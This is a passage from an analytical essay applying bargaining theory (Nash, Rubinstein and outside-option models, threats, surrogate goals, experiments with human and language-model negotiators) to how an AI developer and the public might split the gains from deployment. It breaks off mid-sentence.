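The threat game rewards players for inventing new ways to hurt others. Suppose one player gains an option that costs nothing to use and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2022) points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that, under the coco value, the first player can demand $500 for not using it.

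The coco value follows from five conditions, and Diffractor traces the problem to the one that requires that a new option never lower a player's value. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that this driver swerve some of the time. Having the option to swerve makes the driver worse off, and Diffractor thinks a good rule should allow this.

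Diffractor argues that although people might pay someone who can't avoid harming them, it doesn't follow that they should pay someone who could choose not to. Diffractor therefore keeps the equal split of the surplus but requires the fallback to be a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each party, as a traffic light does, and nobody can gain by ignoring the recommendation while the others follow theirs, so each side wants to carry out its part of the fallback if the talks fail.

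A Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action, is a correlated equilibrium without a shared signal. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria partly because computers can find them much more easily.

In the running example, exclusive deployment is the developer's best choice and acquiescence is the public's, whatever the other side does. No signal could change that, so the original fallback is the only correlated equilibrium, and Diffractor's method gives the developer 0.94 of the total.

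Diffractor admits that the proposal has two big gaps. One is that many games have more than one correlated equilibrium, and the method doesn't specify which to use. In Braithwaite's example, the pianist and the trumpeter each prefer to stay quiet if the other is going to play, so any rota that gives each evening to one of them is a correlated equilibrium. Any such rota is also efficient, which leaves no surplus to split. Choosing the fallback therefore means choosing the rota, which was the original problem.

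The method also doesn't extend easily to more than two parties. Calculating what a group could get without the others requires knowing whether the others would act as a bloc, form smaller alliances or act separately, and Diffractor doesn't settle this.

One commenter on the post objects that Diffractor's method gives parties an extra reason to change their own preferences before the talks. For example, a developer might train its AI to value retaliation for its own sake. Deploying the AI to punish obstruction would then be a sincere response, and the method would have to count it. Another commenter suggests using whatever happens when talks break down as the baseline, but parties who always agree never find out what that is, so they would need evidence from other negotiations that failed.

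### Worse off for having bargained

Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies how distant agents who can't communicate might still settle on a compromise. This requires choosing a fallback for them, and one example shows what can happen if the fallback comes from threats. Two players get 3 each if both serve themselves. One of them can also reduce the other's payoff from 3 to −3 while lowering its own by only 1. With this threat as the fallback, the Nash solution gives the threatened player 2.5 and the other 4.75. Their total is higher than it would have been without an agreement, but the threatened player gets less than the 3 it would have had if both had served themselves.

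In the running example, threats likewise leave the developer with less than the 0.90 it could get alone, even though it is the stronger party.

Treutlein doubts that threats belong in the fallback, partly because people often can't commit to carrying them out. Arguably, rational agents should also refuse to give in to coercion. If so, they shouldn't measure their gains from a fallback that exists only to coerce them.

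Self-serving fallbacks have their own problem when there are more than two parties, because a party that insists on its fallback payoff may be left out. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each serves only itself. The first two can get 8 each by working together, which happens to leave the third with 5. No agreement gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so if the third insists on 15, the other two do better without it.

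A developer and a friendly government might leave out the rest of the public in the same way, without threatening anyone. Treutlein suggests a fallback that accounts for this. It assumes that the other players may form whatever alliances are efficient for them, even if these harm an outsider as a side effect, but won't harm anyone just to gain leverage. This lowers the third player's fallback from 15 to 5.

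### Weighting each side by what it could give

Armstrong's "mutual worth" rule takes power into account directly. It rescales each party's utility to be 0 at the default and 1 if that party controls all of the other side's decisions. The parties then choose the outcome with the largest sum of rescaled utilities. If the slug owns one leaf, the republic could gain only that leaf by controlling the slug, so the rule scales up the republic's utility enormously. The slug's utility shrinks to almost nothing because it could gain a galaxy by controlling the republic.

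In the running example, the default payoffs are 0.90 for the developer and 0.02 for the public. The developer could gain at most 0.10 by controlling the public, and the public could gain 0.98 by controlling the developer. Each unit of control therefore counts almost ten times as much when the developer holds it. The sum is largest when the developer gets everything, which leaves the public with 0, less than the 0.02 it would have had without an agreement.

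Armstrong accepts that a party can lose in this way and mentions a variant that rules out agreements leaving anyone worse off. In the running example, the variant would still give the developer 0.98 of the total and all of the surplus.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, gives a counterexample in which the parties have similar power. Alice and Carol both value resources in proportion to the amount, and Alice brings slightly more, for example 51 units to Carol's 49. Carol would gain more from controlling Alice than Alice would from controlling Carol, so the rule gives Carol's utility slightly less weight, and Alice gets all 100 units. If Carol had brought slightly more than Alice, Carol would have got everything. Armstrong confirms this and adds that Alice might turn down an offer that enriched both of them, because it could put Carol ahead.

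Armstrong argues that the gains outweigh the losses for someone who doesn't know whom they will meet. Wei Dai replies with a case in which Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who now has slightly more than Alice, or Dave, who has almost nothing. Alice has a 50% chance of losing everything and a 50% chance of gaining very little. Armstrong agrees that Alice would prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule here, because the argument assumes complete ignorance. It therefore doesn't apply to a developer with a commanding lead and the public, who both know which of them is stronger.

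Treutlein also objects that maximizing a sum is no reason to choose Armstrong's rule, since every efficient agreement maximizes some weighted sum of utilities.

### Why would the developer accept less than 0.90?

Armstrong's practical reason for giving power so much weight was that a powerful party wouldn't accept equal weighting. The zero and pre-AI baselines have the same main difficulty, because a developer that can get 0.90 by deploying alone has no selfish reason to accept 0.50, let alone 0.225. An arbitrator can recommend these shares, but someone has to bind the developer to them or persuade it to accept them.

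Suppose a law penalizes deployment without an agreement. The penalty must reduce the developer's fallback payoff by more than 0.40 for the developer to prefer 0.50 to deploying alone. But the developer would still bargain for more than 0.50. Under the Nash rule, the two sides get equal shares only if their fallbacks are equal, so the penalty would have to reduce the developer's fallback by 0.88, to 0.02.

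An enforceable ban on deploying without an agreement might be simpler. If the talks failed, the AI would stay switched off, so the actual fallback would be roughly the pre-AI baseline, and even a selfish developer would accept 0.225. The US order that kept two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 shows that a government can do something like this to a company, at least for a few weeks. Possibly nobody could enforce such a ban on a developer that is itself a powerful state.

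Gauthier hoped that self-interest would help motivate people to accept the proviso. People who want to cooperate have reason to accept it, and he thought that cooperation without it tends to be unstable. But this argument applies only to people who expect to gain from cooperating. If the public refused every deal that took advantage of its weakness, a developer that ignored the proviso would get 0.90 instead of 0.94. This loss is small, and it shrinks as the developer becomes more independent.

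Gauthier recognized that unequal technology can hold an unfair arrangement together, and thought this undermined the equality that an impartial morality requires. A lead in AI could be an extreme case of such inequality. The unfair arrangement might last as long as the lead does, or indefinitely if the lead is never lost.

The game theorist Binmore tried to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion for people constrained only by rational self-interest. If his argument works in general, fairness needs no outside enforcement. But it is hard to see how it could work in the running example, because self-interest alone makes the developer reject anything below 0.90. The parties might do better to agree before anyone knows who will have the lead, because nobody can count on 0.90 yet.

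Another reply is that a small share may be enough. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a future in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and people who want as much total wellbeing as possible get all other reachable galaxies. Both groups could consider this close to ideal, even though the first gets a tiny fraction of the resources. If many people's values are this easy to satisfy, a powerful party can give them most of what they want and still keep nearly all the resources.

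Under Mohseni's formula for the public's payoff, a 6% share would restore the public's old position if resources became about 17 times as productive. If they became about 38 times as productive, the same share would give the public 90% of the highest possible payoff, so the developer could keep a 94% share without leaving people poor.

This works for material needs but not for every value. People who want a say in what the AI does to everyone else, or who don't want to depend on the developer, may care about their share of control no matter how rich they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect trade to achieve much less when both parties want as many resources as possible.

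A developer might also accept less because it wants to be fair. Arguments about baselines matter most in that case, because the developer still has to decide how much of its advantage to give up, and the four baselines give very different answers.

### When someone carries out a threat

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about people carrying out threats, which never happens in Nash's model. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

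Even a small risk that the developer and the public both carry out their threats can outweigh the gains from bargaining. If both do, they get 0.09 between them instead of 1. Once the chance of this exceeds about 9%, their expected total falls below the 0.92 they would have had if the developer had deployed alone. The loss is greater on moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness.

Threats may also do damage even if nobody carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. This is a reason to exclude threats even if one cares only about who ends up in control.

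MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a legal ban on such threats would necessarily be stable or acceptable to all sides. The running example shows one reason, since the developer would gain from a ban and the public would lose. If obstruction did only a quarter as much damage, the public would gain and the developer would lose.

Both sides can favor a ban on threats if threats might make the talks fail. Suppose the talks always succeed without threats but sometimes fail with them. With the original numbers, the public also prefers a ban once the chance of failure exceeds about 14%. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing value-destroying threats deserves serious effort, even if it requires some sacrifice. They also note that researchers have written little about the subject publicly, partly because they fear that spreading the idea could encourage threats.

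Surrogate goals can make threats less destructive without banning them or deciding which ones are legitimate. Someone using an AI negotiator gives it an extra goal they don't care about themselves, so that others can threaten this goal instead of something that matters. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a market. Bob could make his AI agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as effective and costs her no more, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

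In the running example, punitive deployment against an obstructive public lowers the developer's payoff by 0.18. Suppose the public's AI negotiator treats the developer harmlessly wasting 0.18 of its own payoff exactly as it would treat punitive deployment. If the two sides agree, the developer still gets 0.875 and the public 0.125. If the talks fail, the public gets −0.05 instead of −0.33, while the developer gets 0.42 either way. With a 10% chance of failure, the public's expected payoff rises from about 0.08 to about 0.11, and the developer's is unchanged.

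In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money, and compared how often the models gave in to each. Their approaches included explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour.

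They also tried a three-step method. The model first decides whether the message contains a threat against the surrogate goal. If it does, the model rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat. It then responds to the rewritten message in a new context, where it can't see that the original threat was harmless and so has no reason to treat it differently from an ordinary one.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method both made the models respond to the two kinds of threat in nearly the same way, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. These side effects matter because an agent that took the surrogate goal too literally might waste its owner's resources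 protecting other people's banknotes.

The tests used older models, including GPT-3.5, which the researchers fine-tuned in April 2024. In early trials, even the stronger models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions against this. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real negotiator might take countermeasures or bring in a third party, and it isn't always clear what the matching response to a harmless threat would be.

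Surrogate goals also work only if the developer believes that the public's negotiator minds the harmless waste as much as punitive deployment. Even then, the developer would be indifferent between the two threats and might still choose the harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the negotiator slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat, which would give the developer a reason to choose the harmless one.

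Surrogate goals can replace only harm that someone threatens for leverage. Exclusive deployment leaves the public with a payoff of 0.02 because the developer wants the AI for its own ends, so it would have no reason to accept a harmless substitute.

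## Modelling the talks as alternating offers

So far, the developer's 0.90 has been its payoff if the talks fail. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules leave out how the talks would fail and what each side would receive in the meantime. Depending on these details, a developer with the same 0.90 can get anything from 0.90 to 0.98 of the total, the whole range the two sides are bargaining over. To find its share, we need to model the talks themselves.

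The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known alternating-offers model in 1982. Two parties, A and B, divide something worth 1. A proposes a division, which B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, a round passes and B makes a counter-offer, and they can keep alternating forever. Neither party gets anything until they agree. The only pressure to settle is that each would rather have a given share now than later. A party's discount factor, δ, is the fraction of a deal's value it keeps if the deal comes one round later, so a party with δ = 0.9 loses 10% of the value by waiting a round.

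### The first proposer's share

Nash's threat game assumes that threats bind both sides, whereas *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) assumes that they don't. If A announces that an offer is final, B ignores this unless A would really be better off walking away after a refusal. Ruling out empty threats leaves only one equilibrium division. If they counted, any division could be an equilibrium, because each side could hold out for its part of it.

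Let x be A's share when A proposes, and y be A's share when B proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to stop the other side from waiting:

1. If A refuses B's offer, A can get x one round later, which is worth δ_A x now. B therefore offers A exactly y = δ_A x.
2. If B refuses A's offer, B can get 1 − y one round later, which is worth δ_B(1 − y) now. A therefore offers B exactly 1 − x = δ_B(1 − y).

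Putting δ_A x in place of y gives 1 − x = δ_B(1 − δ_A x), and solving for x gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Aδ_B).

If both discount factors are 0.9, A gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, and B gets about 0.474. B accepts A's first offer at once, as *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out in restating the result. A bases that offer on what would happen if B rejected it and the bargaining continued.

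Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that nothing else can happen. Keep both discount factors at 0.9 and let M be the most a proposer could get in any equilibrium. A responder accepts anything above 0.9M, because it can't hope for more than M a round later. A proposer can therefore always secure 1 − 0.9M. This means that a responder who refuses can count on at least 0.9(1 − 0.9M), and the current proposer can't get more than what is left:

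M ≤ 1 − 0.9(1 − 0.9M).

Hence M is at most 0.526. The same argument, applied to the least a proposer could get, shows that this is at least 0.526.

### Quick offers and relative impatience

A's advantage from going first comes from the cost of making B wait a round, so it shrinks as rounds get shorter. Let r be a party's impatience rate, the rate at which delay reduces the value of an agreement to it. If a round lasts τ years, the discount factor is e^(−rτ). As τ approaches zero, A's share approaches

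r_B/(r_A + r_B).

If each year of delay reduces a deal's value by 5% for A and 10% for B, A gets about two thirds, whoever makes the first offer. If the reduction is 10% for both and they exchange offers weekly, the first proposer gets about 50.05%.

The split depends only on the ratio of the two impatience rates. A party that loses 0.1% a year also gets two thirds against one that loses 0.2%, although neither has much reason to hurry. This gives the weight p in the weighted Nash solution a definite meaning, because with rapid offers the developer's weight is the public's impatience rate divided by the sum of both rates.

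The prediction is less robust than the formula suggests. Suppose each round costs a party a fixed amount, such as lawyers' fees, instead of a percentage of the deal. According to Binmore and colleagues, the party with the lower cost then gets everything if it proposes first. If A proposes first and pays 0.001 per round while B pays 0.002, A gets the whole deal, worth 1. If their fees are swapped, A gets only 0.001. If the fees are equal, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties waste time before agreeing.

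The model may also fail to predict a single split when the parties can divide the value only in coarse units. If they can split a dollar only into whole cents and each loses less than 1% of the value per round, any split can be an equilibrium. A developer and a public that shared control by allotting seats on a board could easily be in this position, since a seat may be worth much more than what either side loses from a week's delay.

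Adding a third party can also undo the result. In an example of Shaked's, three players take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and all must agree. Any division can be an equilibrium if each discount factor is at least one half, so the single answer depends on treating the public as one party. With several parties, the voting rule matters too. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) studies groups that vote on proposals and may see the talks collapse after any failed vote. Under unanimity, a party with a better fallback always gets more. When fewer votes are enough, a better fallback can reduce what a party expects to get, presumably because the others can keep more for themselves by leaving it out. The developer can't be left out of a deal about its own AI, but a group within the public that has a good fallback could be.

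### Leaving for good

In the basic game, the parties can only agree or keep talking. In this version, the developer can also leave after refusing an offer and deploy alone, which gives it 0.90 and the public 0.02. The AI stays idle during the talks, neither side receives anything until the talks end, and both are equally impatient.

The developer's option to leave affects the deal only if the developer would take it, so it would be a mistake to put 0.90 and 0.02 into the Nash formula, which gives 0.94. If leaving were worth 0.40, the developer could get about 0.50 by staying, so the public would ignore any threat to leave. The *outside-option principle* in economics holds that options a party wouldn't take have no effect on the deal. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) credits it to a 1986 paper by Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky.

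When the developer's fallback is 0.90, its threat to leave is credible, because it won't stay for half. The public therefore has to offer 0.90 but has no reason to offer more. A developer that refuses 0.90 can leave and get 0.90, or keep talking and get the same offer later. So the developer gets 0.90 of the total and none of the surplus. The public gets 0.10, five times its own fallback.

The developer does slightly better if it proposes first and rounds are long. With discount factors of 0.9, the public can get 0.10 by waiting a round, which is worth 0.09 now. The developer therefore offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91, rather than the 0.90 it would get if the public proposed. This extra 0.01 disappears as the rounds get shorter.

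The table compares the two ways of using the same number, with rapid offers and with the public's fallback at 0.02.

| Developer's payoff from deploying alone | Developer's share of the total if this is an outside option | Developer's share of the total if this is the Nash fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The Nash formula always gives the developer more here, but the developer can have a stronger incentive to improve its fallback when that fallback is treated as an outside option. Under the Nash formula, an extra 0.01 of fallback always gains the developer 0.005. With an outside option, the same increase gains it nothing below 0.50 and the full 0.01 above. A developer that already has 0.90 therefore has twice as much reason to invest in doing without the public as it would under the Nash formula. The public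 gains nothing from slightly improving its own outside option. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 leaves the developer at 0.90, whereas the Nash formula would shift 0.015 to the public.

Patience also matters little. If the developer stayed in the talks, its share would depend on how impatient the public was relative to the developer, and would exceed 0.90 only if the public were more than nine times as impatient. At 19 times, the developer would get 0.95.

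The public may not mind waiting at all, because while the AI stays idle, the public keeps the position it had before the AI, worth 0.60 of the total in an earlier example. This patience helps the public only if a law stops the developer from leaving the talks, because otherwise the developer won't wait.

### Earning while the talks go on

A developer could deploy its AI alone without leaving the talks, by selling access to it or using it for its own research while its lawyers negotiate with a government. Suppose the AI produces value worth 1 a year under an agreement. For as long as the talks last without one, the developer receives 0.90 a year and the public 0.02.

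In this case, refusing an offer postpones only the extra 0.08 a year, so the two sides play Rubinstein's game over that surplus instead of the total. With discount factors of 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6% of the surplus. The developer therefore gets about 0.942 of the total if it proposes first and about 0.938 if it proposes second. As the time between offers shrinks, this difference disappears and the developer's share approaches 0.94, which is its fallback payoff plus half of the surplus.

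This is the Nash solution with each side's income during the talks as its fallback. Binmore and colleagues give the example of wage talks during a strike, where the right fallbacks are what the firm and the workers receive while the strike lasts. What either side could get by leaving for good only sets the minimum it must get from a deal.

Relative impatience now affects the result directly. If the developer is twice as impatient as the public, it gets a third of the surplus and about 0.927 of the total. If the public is twice as impatient as the developer, the developer gets about 0.953 of the total.

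A developer often earns something during the talks, though much less than it would from full deployment, and this income may not improve its terms at all. Suppose it can leave for 0.90 and receives 0.60 during the talks, perhaps from a limited release, while the public receives 0.02. Dividing the gains over running income equally would give the developer 0.79. That is less than it could get by leaving, so it gets 0.90, the same as if it had earned nothing during the talks. Its running income has to exceed 0.82 before it gets more than 0.90. At 0.86, it gets 0.92.

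Running income also depends on how the parties treat each other during the talks. If the public obstructs throughout, the developer's payoff during the talks is 0.60 and the public's is −0.05, as in the earlier example. The developer then gets 0.825 of the total, assuming it can't escape the obstruction by leaving. But this result requires the public to want to keep obstructing, and talks of this kind can have more than one equilibrium, as Busch and Wen showed in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995). So 0.94 is a firm prediction only if income during the talks is roughly fixed.

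### Talks that collapse by accident

The talks might also end without either side choosing to end them. A scandal, a change of government or an ultimatum from an ally could make further negotiation impossible, after which the developer deploys alone. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this risk with impatience as a reason to settle. When either pressure becomes very weak, the result approaches a Nash solution, provided that the fallback used is the right one for that pressure.

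Suppose neither party minds delay, but each refusal carries a 10% chance that the talks collapse, leaving the developer with 0.90 and the public with 0.02. A party that refuses is still sure of its fallback, so it risks only its gain above that. A 90% chance of collecting that gain later is worth 0.9 of the gain now. The equations are therefore the same as for running income, with 0.9 as the chance that the talks survive a refusal instead of the discount factor. The first proposer again gets 52.6% of the surplus. As the chance of collapse per round shrinks towards zero, the developer's share of the total approaches 0.94.

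This holds only if the parties agree about the risk of collapse. If the public thinks a collapse in any short period is twice as likely as the developer thinks, the public is more eager to settle, and the developer gets two thirds of the surplus, or about 0.953 of the total. A developer that privately believes the talks are safe can therefore gain by making them look fragile.

In practice, the parties would be impatient as well as worried about a collapse, which makes it harder for the developer to get 0.94 of the total. A payoff that arrives only after an accident is worth less than the same payoff now. If accidents happen at a rate of λ a year and the impatience rate is r, Binmore and colleagues' formula multiplies each side's breakdown payoff by λ/(λ + r). With an impatience rate of 5% and an accident rate of 20% a year, that factor is 0.8, so the fallbacks shrink from 0.90 and 0.02 to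 0.72 and 0.016. The developer's share would then be 0.852.

A developer in that position would be happy for the talks to collapse, and if it can end them itself, it will insist on at least 0.90. The risk that they collapse by accident raises its share above 0.90 only when λ is more than ten times the impatience rate. If the impatience rate is 5% a year, this means the talks would collapse within two years on average. If they would collapse after one year on average, the developer gets about 0.919. The 0.94 result therefore requires λ to be much larger than the impatience rate.

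### Who speaks last

When the developer's 0.90 is an outside option, it gets only 0.90, because the public can always make one more offer before the developer leaves. Binmore and colleagues think this fits traditional face-to-face bargaining, in which a party has to listen to an offer before leaving.

Suppose instead that the developer can leave as soon as the public refuses its offer. With discount factors of 0.9, it would leave. If it stayed, the public would make the next offer, which would give the developer at most 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88. Because that offer would come a round later, it is worth at most about 0.79 now, less than the 0.90 from leaving. The developer can therefore credibly present its offer as final. It offers the public 0.02, or a tiny amount more, and keeps 0.98 of the total, including all of the surplus.

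Quick offers weaken this threat because staying for another round barely reduces the developer's payoff. The developer might then stay if it expected a good offer next. Shaked's 1987 model of such exits was meant for markets where people quickly make binding deals by telephone. He found some equilibria in which the other side believes that an offer is final and others in which it doesn't. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the parties will play, so the developer is guaranteed 0.98 only if it can commit to a single offer or if waiting would substantially reduce its payoff.

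| What deploying alone is | Developer's share of the total | Developer's share of the surplus | Public's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exit, and the public can make a last offer | 0.90 | 0% | 0.10 |
| Income during the talks | 0.94 | 50% | 0.06 |
| The result of an accidental collapse | 0.94 | 50% | 0.06 |
| An exit after one final offer | 0.98 | 100% | 0.02 |

The table assumes rapid offers in the first three rows, equal impatience and, for the collapse, equal beliefs and a risk that outweighs impatience.

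A law that required the developer to give notice before deploying, and let the public make an offer during the notice period, could move 0.08 of the total from the developer to the public, which is as much as the whole surplus. The developer would keep its technology and its legal right to deploy. However, it must be free to change its mind during the notice period, because the public's last offer would come too late if the developer had already committed itself to deploying.

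Some theorists doubt that the order of moves should matter this much. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten analysed a somewhat different bargaining model and reached very different conclusions about outside options. Binmore and colleagues found this worrying but didn't resolve the disagreement, and they called for more research.

### Telling which version fits

A modeller first needs to know whether the parties could still sign a worthwhile agreement after the developer has deployed alone. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can change the terms or switch the model off, so it can deploy today and sign next month. Its revenue in the meantime is running income. A state that used an AI to take permanent control of an economy would leave little to negotiate afterwards, so deploying alone is an exit for that state, even if it builds up to that point gradually.

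The next question is how much the developer actually earns during the talks. In the running example, anything below 0.82 leaves the developer at its floor, so these earnings have to be close to what full deployment would bring. Sales of older models could help a developer survive a long dispute, but they probably shouldn't count unless an agreement would also cover them, since the developer would have that revenue with or without a deal. Anthropic, for example, could still sell its other models while the US government's order kept two offline in June 2026.

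A government could use the same distinction by suspending deployment only while the talks last. This would turn the developer's running income into an outside option and cut its share of the total from 0.94 to 0.90. If the developer could no longer deploy alone after leaving the talks, its floor would also fall.

The collapse version fits when neither side wants to end the talks but an outside event, such as an election or a leak, might end them. A rival's launch could also do so, although it would probably change the fallbacks too. Asking who would be surprised by the end of the talks helps distinguish a collapse from an exit. If the developer could schedule the end, it is an exit, even if the developer later blames outside events.

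Finally, the modeller has to check how long deployment would take after a refusal. If the developer's engineers can deploy the system the same evening, a final offer is plausible. If they need a month, the public has time to respond, and the developer will have trouble convincing anyone that it won't listen.

These signs can conflict. A developer might first make a reversible release that earns it 0.86 a year, then later become able to make an irreversible one. The analyst then has to work backwards from the later stage, because both sides' expectations about it affect what they accept now.

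All of these versions also assume the public knows that the developer's fallback is really 0.90. Suppose it is either 0.90 or 0.80, and only the developer knows which. If a developer with 0.90 got better terms, one with 0.80 would claim to have 0.90. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* proves more generally that, with transferable utility, no procedure that always reaches an efficient agreement can make a party's expected payoff depend on a privately known fallback. In this example, such a procedure would have to give both kinds of developer the same share of the total, and at least 0.90 to keep the stronger one from leaving. The public could try to give a weaker developer less only by accepting that some talks would fail. If the developer's fallback is 0.80, evidence that lets the public verify it could therefore be worth up to 0.10 of the total to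 the public.

### What people do with their fallbacks

The outside-option principle is counterintuitive, so real negotiators may not follow it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested it in the laboratory against the usual practice of treating outside options as Nash fallbacks. Suppose two people divide $10, and one of them can leave with $4 while the other would get nothing. The Nash formula gives the person with the option $7. The outside-option principle gives that person about $5, because nobody would leave with $4 when staying is worth $5. If the option rises to $6, the Nash formula gives $8 and the outside-option principle gives $6.

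The strategic prediction did well compared with the conventional one, which is some reason to take the 0.90 result seriously, even though it seems to give a powerful developer nothing for its power. But the experimenters built their game around voluntary exit, so their result can't show that a real developer's position is an exit rather than running income. Their result also doesn't help much with final offers.

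When the disagreement payoff really is the fallback, people seem to respond to it too little. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had people bargain against changing opponents. The experimenters drew unequal disagreement payoffs at random for each round and told both players the payoffs and the size of the cake. Some played a Nash demand game, in which both players name their demands at once and get their disagreement payoffs if the demands add up to more than the cake. Others bargained without a fixed structure.

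In both games, when their own or their opponent's disagreement payoff changed, people responded only about half as much as the theory predicts. If the Nash solution implies that an extra dollar of disagreement payoff should bring a player 50 cents more, people got about 25. The gap persisted in later rounds and with moderately different stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich show that risk aversion can't explain it. Allowing for random mistakes explained only some of the gap, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could account for the main results.

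This can't carry over directly to the running example. The developer's fallback is 0.88 higher than the public's, which should raise its share by 0.44 from an equal split, to 0.94. Half of that increase would give the developer 0.72, which it would refuse because it can get 0.90 alone. If the public's fallback stays at 0.02, half the predicted response would leave the developer with less than its own fallback whenever that fallback exceeds 0.66. When the developer's advantage is this large, a public that expects something closer to an even split has to accept much less than it considers fair or see the talks fail.

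If the public does accept, its sense of fairness may bring the developer's share down towards 0.90. That would look like the outside-option result, but for a different reason. If the public holds out for more than 0.10, it ends up with 0.02. Laboratory subjects bargaining over modest sums lose little by insisting on fairness, but a government negotiating over an AI might feel that it has too much to lose. A company's board or a state's negotiators may also feel less sympathy for the public than two players in an experiment feel for each other. Both differences suggest that real negotiators would respond to the fallbacks more strongly than the experiment's subjects did, although nobody has tested this at similar stakes.

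### Language models as negotiators

Either side might let AI agents do some of the bargaining. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models each played both buyer and seller in negotiations over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay at most $235,000. People in an earlier experiment with the same house settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint.

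The researchers then changed the prompts to give one or both sides a strong or weak alternative to a deal, together with low or high time pressure. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one. When the prompts also described the house and the local market, these were the median prices:

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
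| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

Three of the models ignored the seller's position, but o4-mini got a much better price when the seller was weak. These models had strong habits, and most of the deals landed near one end of the range whichever side had the advantage. A developer that used such an agent could lose its whole advantage, or gain one that its position didn't give it.

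The test has two weaknesses as evidence on fallbacks. It always changed the alternative and the time pressure together, so even a clear response wouldn't have shown which one mattered. It also used small models from 2024 and 2025, far less capable than those a developer or government would use now.

In a newer experiment, AI agents always voted in line with their groups' fallback payoffs. In Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), three copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B each represented one of three groups. One requested a plan, another (the proposer) chose a single offer, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group got its fallback payoff. Each of the 60 games was played with two copies of the proposer, which gave 120 offers. The voters approved all 37 offers that made every group better off. Each of the other 83 would have left one group with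 fewer points than its fallback, and that group's representative always voted no.

The fallback therefore worked as a floor. But the game allowed only one offer, and every theory described here predicts that a party will accept a last offer above its fallback and reject one below it. Ali also didn't vary the fallbacks, so the experiment can't show whether a better one would win a group more than the minimum.

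Its more surprising result is that only 6 of 60 proposers chose a plan that benefited everyone, even though they saw all the payoffs and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so picking at random would have succeeded half the time. When Ali also showed the proposers how many groups each plan would benefit, 31 of 60 chose a plan that benefited everyone. The parties in Rubinstein's model never waste the surplus like this. In the running example, a proposer that misjudged the public's fallback this badly would leave the developer with 0.90 and the public with 0.02, even though both would have preferred a deal giving the developer 0.94.

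In Rubinstein's model, a more patient party gets more. An owner can tell an AI agent, as it could a human negotiator, to act more patient than the owner really is. If the agent follows the instruction and the other side can't tell, the owner might get better terms than its real patience would bring. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes an experiment on supply-chain talks that varies patience, the type of buyer and which side proposes first. It cautions that the agents' shares of the surplus reflect the prompts as well as the models, so they don't measure a bias that the models would have without those prompts.

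## Adding the pressure of a race

So far, the developer has bargained only with the public. A rival close behind changes the developer's position in three ways. Delay hurts the developer more, because it could lose its lead during the talks. Deploying alone is worth less if the lead won't last. And a developer in a hurry may deploy an AI that isn't safe yet, with terrible results for both itself and the public. These effects differ greatly in size, so it helps to calculate them separately.

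### Delay costs the developer more

Suppose deploying alone provides running income, so the developer earns 0.90 and the public 0.02 while they talk. Both have an impatience rate of 0.5% a month. Each month there is also a 1% chance that a rival overtakes the developer, whose AI then earns nothing, whether or not there is a deal. A month's delay now reduces a deal's value to the developer by 0.5% because it has to wait, and by another 1% because a rival may overtake it in that time. Over short periods the two losses can be added, so the developer's impatience rate becomes 1.5% a month.

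With rapid offers, the developer's share of the total is

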